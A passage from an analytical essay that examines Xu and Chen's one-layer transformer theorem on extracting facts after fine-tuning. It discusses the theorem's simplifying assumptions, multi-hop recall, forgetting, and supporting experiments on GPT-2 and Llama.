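In Xu and Chen's language, each of the $N$ facts also has its own answer token, so two people cannot share a birthplace, as Marie Curie and Benoit Mandelbrot share Warsaw. This matters for fine-tuning, because an answer gains weight along the format token in proportion to the share of practice questions that it answers. With 30 templates, each template loses weight at a rate of about 3.3%. If 5% of the people in the practice questions had been born in Paris, "Paris" would gain weight faster than any template lost it. The model could then answer "Paris" for people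 born elsewhere, unless the negative weights of "Paris" along their names prevented this. Ghosal and colleagues' overused answer "actor" is a failure of this kind, which the theorem rules out by assumption.

Treating each name as a single token also avoids interference between people who share a surname. If "Marie", "Pierre" and "Curie" were separate tokens, training on the sentence about Marie's birthplace would add weight to "Warsaw" along "Curie". This would raise the score of "Warsaw" on questions about Pierre Curie, who was born in Paris. The lemma that an answer never gains weight along another person's name would therefore fail for shared surnames. A ReLU network could still learn to respond to the combination of both names, but the proof would have to track many more interactions.

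Single-token templates probably make extraction look harder than it is. After a name, a real model predicts only the next word or part of a word, so only the first word of a wording competes with the answer. "Was born in", "was raised in" and "was originally from" all begin with "was", so if fine-tuning teaches the model not to output "was" after a question, it suppresses all three. Extraction might then be limited by the number of common first words, which is much smaller than the number of wordings.

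The format token makes questions seem more different from the training text than they really are. Its vector is at right angles to all the others, as if a question shared no words with that text. But "Where was Marie Curie born?" contains "was" and "born", which a real model could use to recognise the relation even before fine-tuning.

The treatment of questions also leads to a prediction that seems wrong for real models. Suppose we fine-tune the network with one format token and then ask about Noether with another, much like training on "Where was she born?" and then asking "What is her birthplace?". The new token is at right angles to the one used in training, so fine-tuning has not changed any weights along it, and none of the fine-tuning questions mentioned Noether. The network therefore responds with a template, as it did before fine-tuning, and every new phrasing would need its own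 training. Chatbots routinely answer questions in phrasings that did not appear word for word in their training, presumably because similar phrasings have similar internal vectors.

Xu and Chen say their results could be extended to other question formats, but they do not prove it. Of the other extensions they mention, allowing a few random contexts is plausible, because attention could learn to suppress each of them. Text in which the irrelevant words change in every sentence would be closer to the task of Vural and colleagues, where the resources needed rise steeply with length. Handling several relations would need a new argument, because suppressing templates does not select the right relation.

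### One layer instead of many

A one-layer network can do only one lookup for each token it outputs. Larger models seem to divide the work differently. A 2023 study by Mor Geva and others followed recall through the layers and, in Ravfogel and colleagues' summary, found that attention moves information about the subject while MLPs perform the lookup. The more recent study by Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that the layers that recall one fact are partly redundant and need not be adjacent.

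These findings limit what one can infer from the one-layer theorem about where a deep model fails. In the theorem, a wrong answer after fine-tuning comes from templates that outscore the right answer in the only MLP. A deep model could retrieve the right answer in a middle layer and lose it later, or compensate for a failure in one place by retrieving the answer in another.

Depth also helps with names that span several tokens. Early layers can combine "Marie" and "Curie" into one vector, which later layers treat as a single subject. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, the structure they find in learned embeddings might appear at intermediate layers of real models. If so, Xu and Chen's single-token subjects resemble the internal vectors of a deep model more than its input.

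Some questions require combining facts. To name the mother of someone's wife, for example, a model must first find the wife and then look up her mother. Xu and Chen's network could memorise the answer as a separate fact, but it could not work it out from the other two facts in one pass.

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the size needed to answer questions that chain $k$ relations together, given $N$ people and $R$ relations. The table gives the sizes for $N = 4{,}096$, $R = 16$ and $k = 3$, without constant factors.

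| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact in each layer | 3 | 19 | 65,536 |
| Store all chains of answers in the person's embedding | 3 | 49,155 | 49,152 |

The first method stores every fact in the MLP. The second needs an embedding with room for all $16^3 = 4{,}096$ possible chains of three relations, so the embedding's size grows exponentially with the chain's length. A counting argument shows that a network that answers in a single pass needs either more weights or larger embeddings, although the bound is loose between the two extremes.

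The network can be smaller if it may write down the intermediate answers. It then outputs the wife's name, reads it as part of the input and looks up her mother. With this chain of thought, one layer is enough for any number of steps, and an embedding dimension of about 195 suffices in the example, again ignoring constant factors. A one-layer theory is therefore less restrictive for models that reason in text than for models that must answer immediately. Xu and Chen's network could not do even this because, as with reversed questions, it learns nothing about what follows an answer.

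### A fixed programme of training

Training on all the sentences at every step removes the randomness of small batches, and the three-stage learning-rate schedule makes it possible to analyse attention and the MLP almost separately. The schedule does not seem necessary in practice, at least when there is no context to filter out. In that setting, Xu and Chen trained the simplified network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5, 64 times the largest value the theorem allows in its last stage. They trained the standard one-layer network with AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and shrinks the weights slightly. Both networks came close to the lowest possible loss, but both runs still used all the data at every step.

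The theorem also covers training only through one round of fine-tuning on facts the network already knows. Developers often continue pre-training on newer text or fine-tune on new facts, and the main danger then is that the model forgets old facts, as happened in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

Orthogonal embeddings prevent the most direct form of this forgetting. The weight of "Warsaw" along "Curie" changes only when an input contains "Curie", so training on new people cannot erase that link. It can still interfere with recall, however. If "Kiel" gains weight along "was born in" while Curie no longer appears in the training text, the "Kiel" neurons are not trained to stay inactive for her. "Kiel" could then outscore "Warsaw" when the network completes a sentence about her birthplace. Training on a few sentences about Curie would probably correct this.

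If the vectors overlap, training on new people can change the link itself, as it does in the single-matrix model of Cabannes and colleagues. How to repair forgetting in a real model depends on which kind it is. Brief retraining on the old facts should restore answers that new ones have merely outscored, but a lost link would have to be learned again. The theorem can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because only outscoring can occur in its network.

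### What the larger models relax

Xu and Chen acknowledge that orthogonal embeddings and the fixed MLP matrix are idealisations that reduce interference, and they leave multiple layers, attention heads and optimisers such as AdamW to future work. They respond to doubts about realism mainly with experiments. In a standard GPT-2, as in the simplified network, accuracy on unpractised questions rises with the number of wordings per fact and the number of practice questions, and falls as the template set grows. They conclude that the simplified model captures key dynamics of modern language models.

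Three experiments on larger models each relax a different set of assumptions. The first trained GPT-2 on the artificial five-token sentences. The second trained it from scratch on sentences about films and their directors, and the third fine-tuned the pre-trained Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals.

| Assumption | GPT-2, artificial sentences | GPT-2, films | Llama, capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
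| One layer, merged and fixed matrices | Relaxed | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| Orthogonal embeddings | Relaxed | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| Names and wordings of one token | Kept | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| One relation in pre-training | Kept | Kept | Relaxed |
| One question format | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| More storage than the facts need | Kept | Kept | Unknown |
| Known number of wordings per fact | Kept | Kept | Relaxed |

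The experiments are good evidence that the trends do not depend on the simplified architecture. The first GPT-2 experiment changes almost everything about the network but keeps the language the same, so the agreement is unlikely to result from merged matrices or orthogonal vectors. The evidence that the trends do not depend on the simplified language is weaker. Only the film experiment combines real names with a known number of wordings, and it still uses one relation and one way of asking about it. The list of film directors is also very small for a network of that size, so the experiment does not test what happens when storage capacity is scarce.

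Similar trends are also weaker evidence for the mechanism than for the predictions, because Ghosal and colleagues' salience account also predicts that accuracy rises with the number of wordings if more wordings mean more sentences about each fact. A sharper test would be to fine-tune the same GPT-2 on "Who is the director of [film]?" and then ask "Which director made [film]?" about films left out of the fine-tuning questions. By the theorem's mechanism, accuracy on the second question should stay where it was before fine-tuning. If it rises almost as much as on the first, the overlap between similar phrasings, which the theorem assumes away, must account for much of the improvement.
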